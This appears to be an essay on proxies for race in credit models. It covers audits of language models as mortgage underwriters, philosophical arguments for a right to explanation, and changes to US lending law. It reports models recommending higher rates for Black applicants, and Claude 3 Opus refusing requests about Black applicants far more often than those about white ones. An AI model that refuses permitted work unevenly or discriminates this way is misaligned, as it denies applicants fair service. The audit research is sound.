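A test of final decisions alone can also miss this reliance. Suppose that changing an applicant's postcode lowers the predicted chance of repayment from 90% to 70%, and the cut-off is 50%. The lender approves the loan either way. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a 2026 audit of mortgage decisions by a language model, accounts for this by measuring both the decision and the margin by which the model favours it. The audit forces the model to choose between approving and denying, and compares Black and White applicants on both measures at each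 level of credit score.

Comparing approval rates between groups is weaker evidence of whether a model relies on a protected attribute. The rates may differ because applicants differ in ways the lender may lawfully consider, or match because the model favours a group through one proxy and penalises it through another.

### When the proxy also predicts repayment

So far, postcode has mattered only because it revealed the group, but in practice it might also predict repayment for other reasons. For example, a factory closure could put many residents out of work, or falling house prices could leave them unable to sell.

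Suppose the lender trains its model on repayment instead of past approvals, in two towns where the groups are divided between postcodes as before. In the first town, 70% of A and 40% of B repay, wherever they live. In the second, 64% of borrowers in postcode 2 and 46% in postcode 1 repay, whichever group they belong to. A model given only the postcode learns the same two repayment rates in both towns. In the first town it is using postcode as a stand-in for group, whereas in the second, postcode would predict repayment just as well if both groups were spread evenly across the town.

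This model consists of two numbers, so a lender could understand it completely and still not know which kind of town it was lending in. To find out, the lender would have to compare repayment by group within each postcode, using data that the model was never given. Knowing that the model relied on postcode would not be enough to determine whether it discriminated, as with the nonintuitive models that Selbst and Barocas describe.

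Most real cases probably fall between these two towns. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to race, neighbourhood deserves a weight of 0.3 in the formula for interest rates. If the lender deletes race and *r* is 0.6, the model gives neighbourhood a weight of 0.9. A third of that weight reflects local risk, and the rest stands in for race. Deleting neighbourhood would discard real information about risk, but keeping it would retain most of the problem.

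Where the law still applies a test of business necessity, the test might exclude few variables from machine learning models. Grabowicz and colleagues point out that a company could claim business necessity for any variable that improves its model's predictions. They also note that courts decide case by case which variables are acceptable. The University of California, Berkeley, admitted women to graduate study less often than men, but the women had applied to departments with lower admission rates, and the process was judged legal. A model of those admissions could therefore use the choice of department, even though sex influenced that choice.

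Allowing a model to use a variable leaves open how much weight that variable should get. Grabowicz and colleagues argue that without a limit on how much influence can pass through a permitted variable, people can use it to discriminate, as banks did with neighbourhoods. In the example above, a court might reasonably allow a weight of 0.3 on neighbourhood but object to 0.9.

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) analyzes confidential data on mortgage applications, including recommendations from government underwriting software that is not given the applicant's race. The software was still less likely to approve minority applicants than White ones. Minority applicants also tended to have significantly lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their means. Such risk factors explained most of the racial gap in lenders' own denials, leaving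 one or two percentage points, some of which may reflect risks the data did not capture.

These results suggest that a gap in approvals need not come from a model inferring which applicants are Black. The underlying variables may still reflect past discrimination in jobs, housing or credit, as a credit score can even when it predicts repayment accurately. Whether a lender may use such a score anyway is a legal and ethical question that predictive accuracy cannot settle.

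Andreas Fuster and colleagues tried to separate these mechanisms in *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), a study of nearly ten million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. They predicted default with traditional statistical models and with machine learning, then compared the results for each borrower. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than White borrowers to look safer under machine learning.

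Fuster and colleagues considered two explanations. With triangulation, the machine learning model reconstructs race from the permitted variables. With flexibility, it captures the relationship between those variables and default more accurately. For example, if the risk of default rises steeply below a certain income, a linear model will understate the risk of the poorest borrowers. A flexible model will correct this, and the correction will hurt any group with a larger share of people below that income, even if the model cannot tell the groups apart. The researchers attributed most of the increased disparity in interest rates to flexibility.

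This weakens a popular worry about opaque models, that the main danger is hidden features that detect race. Triangulation is still possible, and there might be more of it when a lender has richer data than a mortgage file. But even if a lender ruled it out entirely, a more accurate model could still widen the gap between groups.

### Language models as mortgage underwriters

Researchers can easily test whether a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, relies on a protected attribute, because the loan application is text and they can change one line of it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for each combination of race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan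 and at what interest rate.

The model recommended approval for Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than for otherwise identical white applicants. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have had the same effect. Black applicants also got interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher on average. The disparities were largest for people with weak credit. At a credit score of 654, the gap was about 13 percentage points in approvals and 0.47 percentage points in interest. The higher rate would cost a borrower with an average-sized loan around $35,000 over 30 years.

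Bowen and colleagues repeated the test on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and all eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Approval results varied more across models. Meta's Llama 3 models approved almost everyone, which left little room for a racial gap. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every request about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, and its refusals often cited the mention of race. Among the requests it answered, it approved Black applicants 9.8 percentage points less often. An audit that counted only completed decisions would have missed the difference in response rates.

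This experiment is strong evidence of reliance on race, since matched applications differed only in the stated race. But a lender could leave race out, so two further experiments are more relevant to proxies. In one, Bowen and colleagues replaced the stated race with names that more than 80% of people in an earlier survey had perceived as Black or as white. Applicants with Black names were approved 1.3 points less often and received rates 0.10 points higher. In the other, they changed the applicant's city to the one with the highest or lowest share of Black residents in its state. Rates were 0.06 points higher in the cities with the highest share, and the difference in approvals was too small to distinguish from chance.

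The effects of names were 15% to 29% as large as the effects of stating race, so the model responded to the proxies, but much less than to race itself. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that names and cities can also suggest things other than race, such as social class or local economic conditions. Cities may have had a weak effect partly because they were a weak signal of race. In twelve states, the share of Black residents differed by less than five percentage points between the two cities.

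In slides for a January 2026 conference, the same team (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 1,000 loans for which the borrowers' real credit scores and later payments were known. When the model was not given race, it recommended rates 0.30 points higher for Black borrowers. After the researchers accounted for credit score, debt relative to income and the size of the loan relative to the property, the gap fell to 0.06 points, a difference that could be due to chance. When the model was given race, a gap of 0.43 points remained after the same adjustments.

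Deleting race worked fairly well for this model. Most of the remaining gap came through ordinary measures of credit risk, which is the hard case again. Black and white borrowers in the sample fell behind on payments at similar rates, and Bowen and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra penalty for disclosed race would not raise a lender's profits. But the estimated difference in delinquency was 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of 4.2, so the data could not rule out a fairly large difference in either direction.

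Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested whether neighbourhood could produce disparities when the application did not include the applicant's race. They started with 8,373 real, denied applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. For each one, they made a second version that kept the applicant's finances but replaced the neighbourhood data with data from a mostly White area with a similar income level in the same metropolitan region.

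Of four small open models given both versions, three denied the version from the minority neighbourhood significantly more often. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications with data from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the same applications with data from White ones. A version of Llama trained further on financial text showed a gap of 13 percentage points in the same comparison. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap.

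The neighbourhood data included the percentage of minority residents, so the models did not have to infer an area's racial make-up from a less direct clue such as a postcode. A lender could remove this proxy by deleting that one variable. Agarwal and colleagues show that models will use such a variable when they have it, but not that models can reconstruct race from finances alone.

When a model denied both versions of an application, it also usually listed more reasons for the version from the minority neighbourhood. The models had to choose these reasons from the nine standard codes that US mortgage lenders use to report denials, such as credit history or insufficient cash. Mistral-7B's approval rates differed little by neighbourhood, but the difference in the number of reasons it listed was significant in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and group.

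The two mortgage studies reached different results on how easily a lender can fix the problem by changing the model's instructions. Bowen and colleagues added an instruction to "use no bias", which eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's gap in approvals and cut its gap in interest rates by about 60%. An instruction to comply with fair lending law worked less well. Agarwal and colleagues tried three instructions, including one that neighbourhood demographics must not influence the decision. None reduced the disparities consistently, and in some conditions the disparities grew. The studies used different models and different signals of race, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results. A lender therefore cannot assume that an instruction that worked on one model will work on another.

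Results for one generation of models also don't reliably predict results for the next. Bowen and colleagues suggested that the patterns they found in 2024 might persist, and the four models that Agarwal and colleagues tested were also old and small by the standards of late 2026. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models on hiring, with 24,024 pairs of applications for each, and found that the direction of bias had reversed over time. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, strongly favoured names associated with White people. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured names associated with Black people, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant preference. Hiring is a different task from lending, and a model might be even-handed in one but not the other. Still, anyone using the 2024 mortgage results as evidence about a current model would need to rerun the test on that model.

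### Proxies in an enforcement case

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. According to the attorney general, Earnest's underwriting model used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants in approvals and loan terms. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had trained a model on arbitrary human decisions and had failed to test its models for disparate impact.

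A college's default rate works much like the postcode in the example. It may help predict how well graduates can repay, perhaps because the college prepares them badly for work. But it also carries information about race, since colleges differ in whom they enrol, and using it means judging each applicant by the record of other people who studied there. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided how much of the variable's influence Earnest could have justified. Massachusetts could pursue the matter under its own law, and state law has become more important now that federal regulators have largely withdrawn from disparate impact in consumer credit.

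Earnest's problem did not depend on its model being opaque. The college default rate was a named input variable, and the company could have tested its likely effect on different groups without examining any network's internal state. The allegation that Earnest failed to test this more directly supports a duty to check for reliance on protected attributes than a duty to understand the whole model.

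Variables that lenders have adopted more recently raise the same concern. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported a US Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. The article links the warning to Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr. The warning probably comes from one of two speeches he had given within the previous week, either *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* (2026) on 12 November or *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026) on 16 November.

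It is hard to decide whether lenders should use rent and employment records. Someone who has paid rent on time for years has shown they can make regular payments, and a lender that counts this might approve people whom a conventional credit score would exclude. But a gap in employment may reflect maternity leave or illness, so a model that penalises gaps could penalise women or disabled people. To benefit from such records, a lender would have to test what they add to its predictions within each group, and to do that it would need to know, or at least estimate, which group each person belongs to.

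## Why might a person be owed the reasons for a decision?

A lender could test its model on every group, find no reliance on race or sex, and still refuse an applicant without telling her why. Philosophers disagree about whether that wrongs her. Their disagreement bears on step 5 of the argument, that whoever is accountable for a decision must be able to find out what the model relied on. That step needs a moral principle to support it. Depending on the principle, the lender might owe its reasons to the applicant or only to an inspector.

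### Acting on the rules and correcting them

In 2009 Washington, D.C., set out to improve its schools and introduced a model that rated teachers. Some lost their jobs because of their scores, and they could find nobody to explain why. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people in this position have a right to an explanation because they have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. This covers having a say in an institution's rules, adjusting one's behaviour to them, and getting mistakes and unfair decisions put right. Her argument runs:

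1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within institutions that have power over them and that they cannot reasonably avoid.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. Therefore, people subject to such institutions have a right to explanations.

Premise 1 covers private companies that distribute important goods, so it can apply to lenders. Vredenburgh also sees a rationale for the American practice of explaining every credit refusal, since more is at stake in a single refusal than in a single employer's rejection.

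Against premise 3, an opponent could say that people need only evidence of wrongdoing. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. Each application included a personality test, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father used the score as evidence to file a discrimination complaint, even though no employer had explained its decision. Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer. Most people who learned that they had scored red would not know what the score was supposed to measure or whether it was relevant to the job. To challenge it, they would need the employer's reasons for using it.

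The difficulty with premise 4 is that a simple explanation may omit what the applicant needs, a detailed one may be useless without an expert, and tailoring explanations to each person is expensive. Vredenburgh therefore limits what institutions owe. They must state their rules in general terms, give the reasons for them, and explain what tends to produce the results the rules reward, such as repaying a loan. They must also provide free experts, much as welfare offices provide caseworkers. They do not have to trace how the model processed one person's file.

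Knowing a system's general rules can be enough to expose a mistake. An Australian system that looked for overpaid welfare benefits assumed that people earned their income evenly through the year, so it sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners publicised the method, recipients could correct their own notices.

A trained model is a harder case because nobody wrote its rules. Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model that imitates it and stating the simpler model's rules. She accepts, for the sake of argument, that some of these summaries will be inaccurate. When the stakes are high and a system distributes harms or entitlements, she would forbid opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply.

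A lender that cannot interpret its own model might truthfully say that it considers income, debt and time at an address, without knowing that a learned feature combines them into a proxy for race. An applicant's right to the lender's reasons is worth little unless the lender can discover them, so Vredenburgh's argument also gives some support to step 5.

### Legitimate power

Lazar (2024), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from power instead of the interests of the person refused. In outline:

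1. Those who govern others must follow proper procedures and have the right to govern.
2. They meet these standards only if the community that authorises them can tell that they do.
3. The community can tell only if those who govern can explain their decisions.
4. Therefore, those who govern by means of opaque systems owe the community explanations.

To support premise 2, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. A constable then orders a passer-by to pick up someone else's litter. The constable cannot prove that the town appointed anyone, and the passer-by cannot check. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables authority, because authority depends partly on people being able to know about it.

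These explanations must make sense to a reasonably competent citizen, and they usually concern the decision system as a whole. They should show which rules the system applied, what data its developers used, whether it treated like cases alike, and who authorised it. Lazar also thinks some data should not count even if it is predictive, such as browsing history in judging someone's creditworthiness. By this standard, the bank that refused Lucie would have to disclose whether it used her Twitter account. It would not have to explain what the number 13,483 meant inside its network, because Lazar does not think legitimacy requires a technical account of a model's inner workings.

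One objection to explaining decisions is that applicants who know the rules will game them. Lazar replies that the community's representatives can receive the explanation on its behalf. This answers the objection, but the refused applicant still receives no explanation herself.

It is also unclear how far the argument applies to lending. Lazar counts decisions about creditworthiness as exercises of power, but applies the strictest requirements to governing, which means deciding, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution functions. Government agencies and large online platforms are the main examples. A bank that sets criteria for its own loans fits this description less well than a scoring service that most lenders depend on.

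### Respect and accountability

A third argument is that respect for persons requires anyone who makes decisions about an important part of another person's life to treat that person as someone who has their own goals and can judge whether a reason is good. On this view, a refusal without reasons gives the person nothing to judge, so the decision-maker owes them reasons.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, describes several related arguments. Vaassen holds that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals. Chan argues that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis or recommendation to respect a patient's dignity and autonomy. Meyerson and Mackenzie hold that defendants should have a chance to be heard even when the court could reach the right verdict without hearing them. If that is correct, an applicant might deserve reasons even when she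 could not use them.

The argument needs some limit, since few people think that a stranger who declines a date owes an explanation. A defender could limit it to high-stakes decisions made by institutions with power over the person. Within that limit, it requires more than Vredenburgh's argument does. A general statement of the lender's rules does not explain why the lender refused a particular applicant. A plausible story composed afterwards would also be inadequate, because she would be assessing reasons that nobody had acted on.

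The fourth argument concerns accountability. When a decision goes wrong, someone should be able to explain why and correct it. A loan officer who merely followed an opaque model can only point to the model, and its developers may be unable to explain its output. Therefore, an institution should not use a model this way unless someone can answer for the result.

Some philosophers worry that nobody will be responsible for a decision, a problem they call a responsibility gap, while others doubt that such gaps exist. There may be no gap in law, at least, since Finland's regulator holds banks responsible even for scores they buy from others. But a bank can accept responsibility and pay a fine without knowing how to prevent the next mistake.

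How much of the model somebody must understand is a separate question. Lazar wants explanations that trace the contributions of the people behind a system, and records of who chose the data, the training objective and the cut-off would supply much of that information. Engineers can also diagnose some mistakes without examining the model's internals. When Tesla's driving software classified the full moon as an amber traffic light, the moon's shape and colour made the cause fairly obvious. Buijsman expects subtler mistakes to be harder to trace, and thinks explanations could help engineers make more precise repairs. He concedes that this may be partly wishful thinking, because engineers have few ways to change a network's behaviour other than retraining it.

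### Contesting one decision and changing the next

An applicant refused a loan might want to show that the decision was wrong and have it reversed, which requires contestability. Or she might want to know how to succeed next time, which requires recourse, the ability to obtain a different decision by changing one's circumstances. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes both from the justification of a model, which concerns whether an institution should use it at all.

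The moral case for contestability is that people should not have to live with an institution's errors or unlawful choices. Huang and Grote hold that applicants should receive enough information to show a serious possibility of error and so trigger a review, without having to prove their case from the start.

Huang and Grote describe two moral foundations for recourse. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that people can carry out long-term plans only if institutions are regular and understandable enough for them to overcome setbacks. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien appeal to the capability approach, which holds that what matters is people's real options to live in ways they value. By this standard, advice to earn another £50,000 would add little to most applicants' options.

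The same information rarely works both as advice and as grounds for a review. An applicant told "You would have got the loan if you were white" can't act on it, but has a powerful reason to demand a review. Advice she can use, such as "You would have got it with a higher salary", may conceal discrimination. In the earlier example, the model trained on a prejudiced clerk's decisions charged applicants on an average salary 6.6% in postcode 1, where most of group B lived, while a fair clerk would have charged 6%. An applicant there could get the fair rate by earning enough to lower hers by 0.6 points, so the advice would be accurate, but she would need the higher salary only to offset the clerk's prejudice.

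Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, objects that recourse can also increase an institution's power over people. If a child protection system tells parents what they must change to keep their child, such as moving house or getting mental health treatment, they can hardly refuse, and they cannot check whether the advice makes sense. Pamuk grants that correct advice helps people reach their goals but argues that it makes them dependent on a system they cannot question. She proposes instead a public justification of the whole system, covering how it distributes benefits and burdens and who is responsible.

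Her objection is strongest when the state gives advice that intrudes deeply on someone's private life. Advice to pay down a credit card is less intrusive. Offering recourse alongside a public justification also seems better than withholding recourse, since a parent at risk of losing a child cannot wait for political reform.

### What is wrong with relying on a protected attribute?

People who agree that an applicant deserves reasons can still disagree about why race or sex would be a bad reason. Some philosophers think discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful, and others because of the harm it does.

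Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans some of them by treating them as having less moral worth than others. Whether an act demeans depends on its meaning in its social and historical setting, so a person can demean others without intending to. Benjamin Eidelson focuses instead on how the decision-maker deliberates. In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), he argues that discrimination shows disrespect when the decision-maker gives too little weight to someone's interests or to their standing as an individual who makes their own choices. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Born Free and Equal?* (2013) that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off.

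These accounts lead to different conclusions about an unintended proxy. Suppose the lender in the interest rate example removed race from its data, trained its model in good faith, and does not know that postcode now partly stands in for race.

On a harm-based account, the lender's innocence makes no difference to whether borrowers have a complaint. Borrowers in postcode 1 pay 0.6 points more than they should, including the fifth of group A who live there. Members of group B in postcode 2 pay 0.6 points less than they should, but group B still does worse overall because four in five of its members live in postcode 1.

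On Eidelson's account, it is harder to say that the lender did wrong. The clerk whose decisions trained the model showed disrespect, but nobody at the lender gave group B's interests too little weight. That would change if the lender discovered the pattern and kept using the model. A lender that never checked for such a pattern might also be showing that it cared too little, and without some duty to check, it could use the model's opacity as an excuse.

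Hellman judges a practice by what it means. After decades of redlining, an announced surcharge for a Black neighbourhood could well demean the people who live there, but an unnoticed mixture of two hundred variables has no obvious public meaning. In later work on indirect discrimination, however, Hellman argues that people also have a reason not to compound earlier injustice. A lender could unintentionally compound that injustice by charging more in a neighbourhood that past discrimination had made poor.

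The accounts also differ on cases where a model's reliance on race changes no decision. If stating that an applicant is Black lowers the predicted chance of repayment but leaves it above the cut-off, the applicant gets the same loan, so there is little to object to on a harm-based account. Someone who thinks discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful might still object, particularly if the lender knew the model relied on race.

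What an investigator must find out depends on which account is right. To measure harm, the investigator must compare what people pay under this model with what they would pay under a fairer one, which doesn't require examining the learned features. To judge disrespect in Eidelson's sense, they must find out what the lender's staff knew and how they responded, and the evidence for that is more likely to be in emails and test reports than in the network. To judge whether a practice demeans people, they must know which characteristic the model uses and what using it means in that society. To tell whether the lender is compounding an injustice, they must find out why the characteristic predicts repayment, which a lender may not know even if it understands its model completely, as in the example of the two towns.

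Huang and Grote focus on the individual applicant. They argue that if changing only a protected attribute would have reversed the decision, this is evidence that the applicant's opportunities depended on something with no legitimate connection to merit. The applicant could object on these grounds even if the model performed equally well for every group. None of these accounts requires anyone to follow the model's whole calculation.

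### Is there a double standard?

People are opaque too. A loan officer may sincerely say that she refused an application because of the applicant's debts when the real reason was his accent. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of algorithms often demand more transparency from them than they expect of people. When we ask a person for an explanation, we accept one in terms of beliefs, aims and reasons, without asking what their neurons were doing.

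This is a good objection to demanding that a lender explain every step of a neural network's calculation, but it is weaker against the arguments above. Vredenburgh applies the same right to human bureaucracies, and one of her main examples is Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a court prosecutes a man without ever telling him the charge. Lazar replies that nobody has to read an official's mind for an institution to say which procedure it followed, what evidence it used and who had authority to decide. Buijsman adds that even an imperfect explanation from a person gives others something to evaluate.

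There is also reason to expect more of a model than of one loan officer. A prejudiced officer affects only the applicants she handles, and another officer might treat them fairly. A model used throughout a bank applies the same mistake to everyone, and if several banks buy it, applicants may have nowhere else to go.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2018 that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect, provided regulation required companies to keep the right records. Investigators could examine the data and the objective a company had chosen. They could also change one fact about an applicant, such as race, and rerun the model, as Bowen and colleagues later did with mortgage applications. They could not run the same test on a loan officer, who would remember the applicant's first assessment.

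This seriously challenges the idea that opacity makes models worse than people. It also weakens the double-standard objection, because if a model is easier to test, it is reasonable to ask for more testing. But the tests that Kleinberg and colleagues have in mind mainly help investigators with access to the model and its data. They do not show that anyone owes the applicant an explanation.

### Do explanations serve these ends?

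Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), doubts that interpretability is necessary for the purposes people usually cite. As Buijsman reports her argument, a decision-maker can be justified in trusting a reliable system without knowing how it works, much as doctors prescribe some drugs without anyone knowing how they work. Developers can look for discrimination in the distribution of outcomes and correct it without an interpretable model. To combine a system's output with their own judgement, people need to know only which features it used.

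Buijsman replies that the accuracy of the final decision is what matters, and that a person often makes this decision with advice from the model. In one experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, largely because they kept their first answer in 72% of the cases where the system disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those using an 85% accurate system did worse than those using a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

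These results show that accuracy alone does not guarantee good decisions, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that the usual explanations have brought little or no improvement in most experiments, though a few explanations designed for a particular task have done better. He also accepts that if an opaque system produced better results despite these problems, his argument from outcomes would give no reason to reject it.

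Krishnan is right that much can be done about discrimination from outside the model. The tests in the previous section detected reliance on race and on neighbourhood without examining any network's internals. Outcome distributions alone are weaker evidence of such reliance.

Buijsman suggests giving models tasks that leave people able to explain the final decision. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without seeing the model's advice. Every refusal then comes from a person who can give reasons for it. A lender could do the same, but this might not remove the problem of proxies. If the model fast-tracked mostly applicants from group A, group B would face more scrutiny and more refusals, and employees would sincerely explain each refusal without mentioning the model.

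Other critics accept that explanations can be useful but deny that people have a general right to them. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the kind of explanation people want is difficult, perhaps impossible, to get from automated systems, and recommends evaluating outcomes instead. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases such a right is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to secure what people care about. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think these cases are too rare to support a right.

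It is hard to know how many mistakes only an explanation would reveal, because an institution that gives no explanations will not have counted them. Huang and Grote reply to these critics that the proposed alternatives give the individual no role. That is a real drawback, although someone who cares only about reducing the number of bad decisions may accept it.

In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz argue that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to an explanation. An explanation serves that interest only if it is true and can be independently checked. In some decisions, people have to discover the right criteria as they go. Choosing whom to hire for an unusual job might be an example. Cordasco and Véliz argue that requiring full explanations for such decisions would make them less accurate, whether a person or an AI system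 makes them.

This is a problem for any version of the right that covers every important decision. It may not defeat Vredenburgh's version, which requires general rules but allows them to be more abstract in some settings than in others. Lending is also an intermediate case, because the lender knows in advance that it wants to predict repayment but uses the model to find out how. Cordasco and Véliz accept that legality, fairness and trust can still justify full explanations. A suspicion that a lender used race or sex would raise questions of at least legality and fairness.

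### Who should receive the explanation?

The argument from respect gives the strongest support for telling a person why a lender refused her in particular. The argument from self-advocacy supports giving her a more general explanation and help in using it. To contest the refusal, she needs enough information about her own case to trigger a review, and for recourse she needs advice she can act on.

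The legitimacy argument mainly supports explanations to the public or its representatives. Accountability requires someone who can answer for the decision, but that person could answer to a regulator or a court rather than to the applicant. Objecting to discrimination because it harms people supports oversight of outcomes, and objecting because it disrespects them supports an inquiry into what the lender knew. An institution with access to the model, the data and the lender's records could do either without the applicant seeing an explanation.

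## What does the law require a lender to explain?

American and European law already require lenders to give some explanation of credit decisions. Suppose that Lucie, whose bank could not tell her what the number 13,483 in its network meant, applies for a personal loan in December 2026. The bank's model never receives her race, but it uses her postcode partly as a stand-in for race, and nobody at the bank knows this. The bank refuses her. An American bank would have to give her a short list of reasons, while at a European bank she could ask how it used her data and have a person review the decision. Neither American nor European law clearly requires the bank to discover that the model relied on a proxy for race and tell her.

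### The American notice of reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require a lender to notify a refused applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. This adverse action notice must either state the reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. A lender cannot simply write that she fell short of its minimum score or did not meet its internal standards.

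Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must relate to factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender cannot leave out a principal reason even if its connection with creditworthiness would puzzle the applicant. If the age of Lucie's car counted heavily against her, the bank has to say so. But it does not have to say how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she has lived at her address for too short a time. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant.

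Lenders have some choice in how they pick the reasons. Suppose the bank uses a scorecard with three factors and a pass mark of 70, and Lucie scores 60.

| | Lucie | Average of applicants at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 32 | 45 |
| Repayment record | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Time at address | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 60 | 72 | 89 |

The commentary allows the bank to compare her with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Compared with them, she falls furthest short on her repayment record, by 8 points. The bank may also compare her with all applicants, in which case she falls furthest short on income, by 15 points. It could therefore lawfully put either reason first. Here the bank could list all three factors, but with 600 variables and room for about four reasons, the choice of comparison might change the whole list.

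A neural network makes this harder because it does not assign separate points for income or time at address. Before the bank can rank the reasons for Lucie's score, it must divide the score among the inputs and be confident that the division reflects what the network did.

### The withdrawn circulars

In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated that a lender could not excuse itself from giving specific reasons for denying credit on the grounds that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders that used them had to be able to check that the approximation was accurate, which might not be possible with less interpretable models.

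The sample form in Regulation B has a checklist of common reasons. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB took the view that a lender could not tick the nearest box if it did not give the real reason. For example, if an algorithm had refused an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents on subjects ranging from overdraft fees to medical debt, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Because the withdrawal was so broad, it is weak evidence that the agency now accepts complexity as an excuse. The circulars interpreted the duty to give reasons, but the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide for lawyers from the National Consumer Law Center, lists adverse action notices among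 the provisions the agency left unchanged when it rewrote other parts of the regulation in 2026.

A bank that cannot identify its principal reasons and makes some up therefore still breaks the rules. However, there is no longer a federal statement to that effect, and the bank may reasonably expect less enforcement.

This duty is the most direct support in American law for step 5 of the argument, that whoever answers for a decision must be able to find out what the model relied on. It applies to every refusal, whether or not anyone suspects discrimination, and a lender cannot meet it reliably without knowing something about how its model used the applicant's file. However, it covers only the principal reasons, and lenders normally state these as input variables. Lucie's bank might send her an accurate notice listing "income" and "length of residence" that gave her no reason to suspect its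 network had combined both with her postcode into a proxy for race.

### The end of the effects test

Regulation B recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test", from 1977 until 21 July 2026, when a rule removing it took effect. Under the new commentary, a lender may use criteria that are neutral on their face unless they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of protected characteristics.

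The legal dispute is about the wording of the Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and the other listed characteristics. The CFPB argues that this phrase does not refer to effects. It contrasts the phrase with the Fair Housing Act, which forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. In 2015, the Supreme Court treated those words as central when it accepted disparate-impact claims about housing.

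Opponents reply that the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans has no such words either, yet the Court applied disparate impact to it. The CFPB answers that this part contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless unless disparate-impact claims were possible, and that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no similar exemption. Opponents also cite a 1976 Senate report, which stated that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Federal Reserve relied on that report when it first wrote the effects test into the regulation.

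Both readings are arguable. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, and the appeals courts that accepted or assumed disparate impact in credit cases did so with little analysis of the text. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the CFPB received opposed the change.

Many of those opponents argued that disparate impact was especially important for automated credit models because it is hard to prove that anyone intended what a model does. The CFPB replied that a neutral policy can still break the law if it is a proxy or pretext for discrimination. It also said that disparate-impact liability might burden AI developers and so hold back models that could widen access to credit.

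In a smaller change, the agency also deleted a warning from its commentary on credit scoring that neutral factors in a scoring system could still fail the effects test. It kept the statement that scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively and thus avoid problems of disparate treatment". That statement is reasonable for a scorecard whose factors an analyst chose and can read. It is much less reliable for a trained network, which applies the same formula to everyone but may have learned one that uses a proxy for race.

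### What the new rule does to the argument

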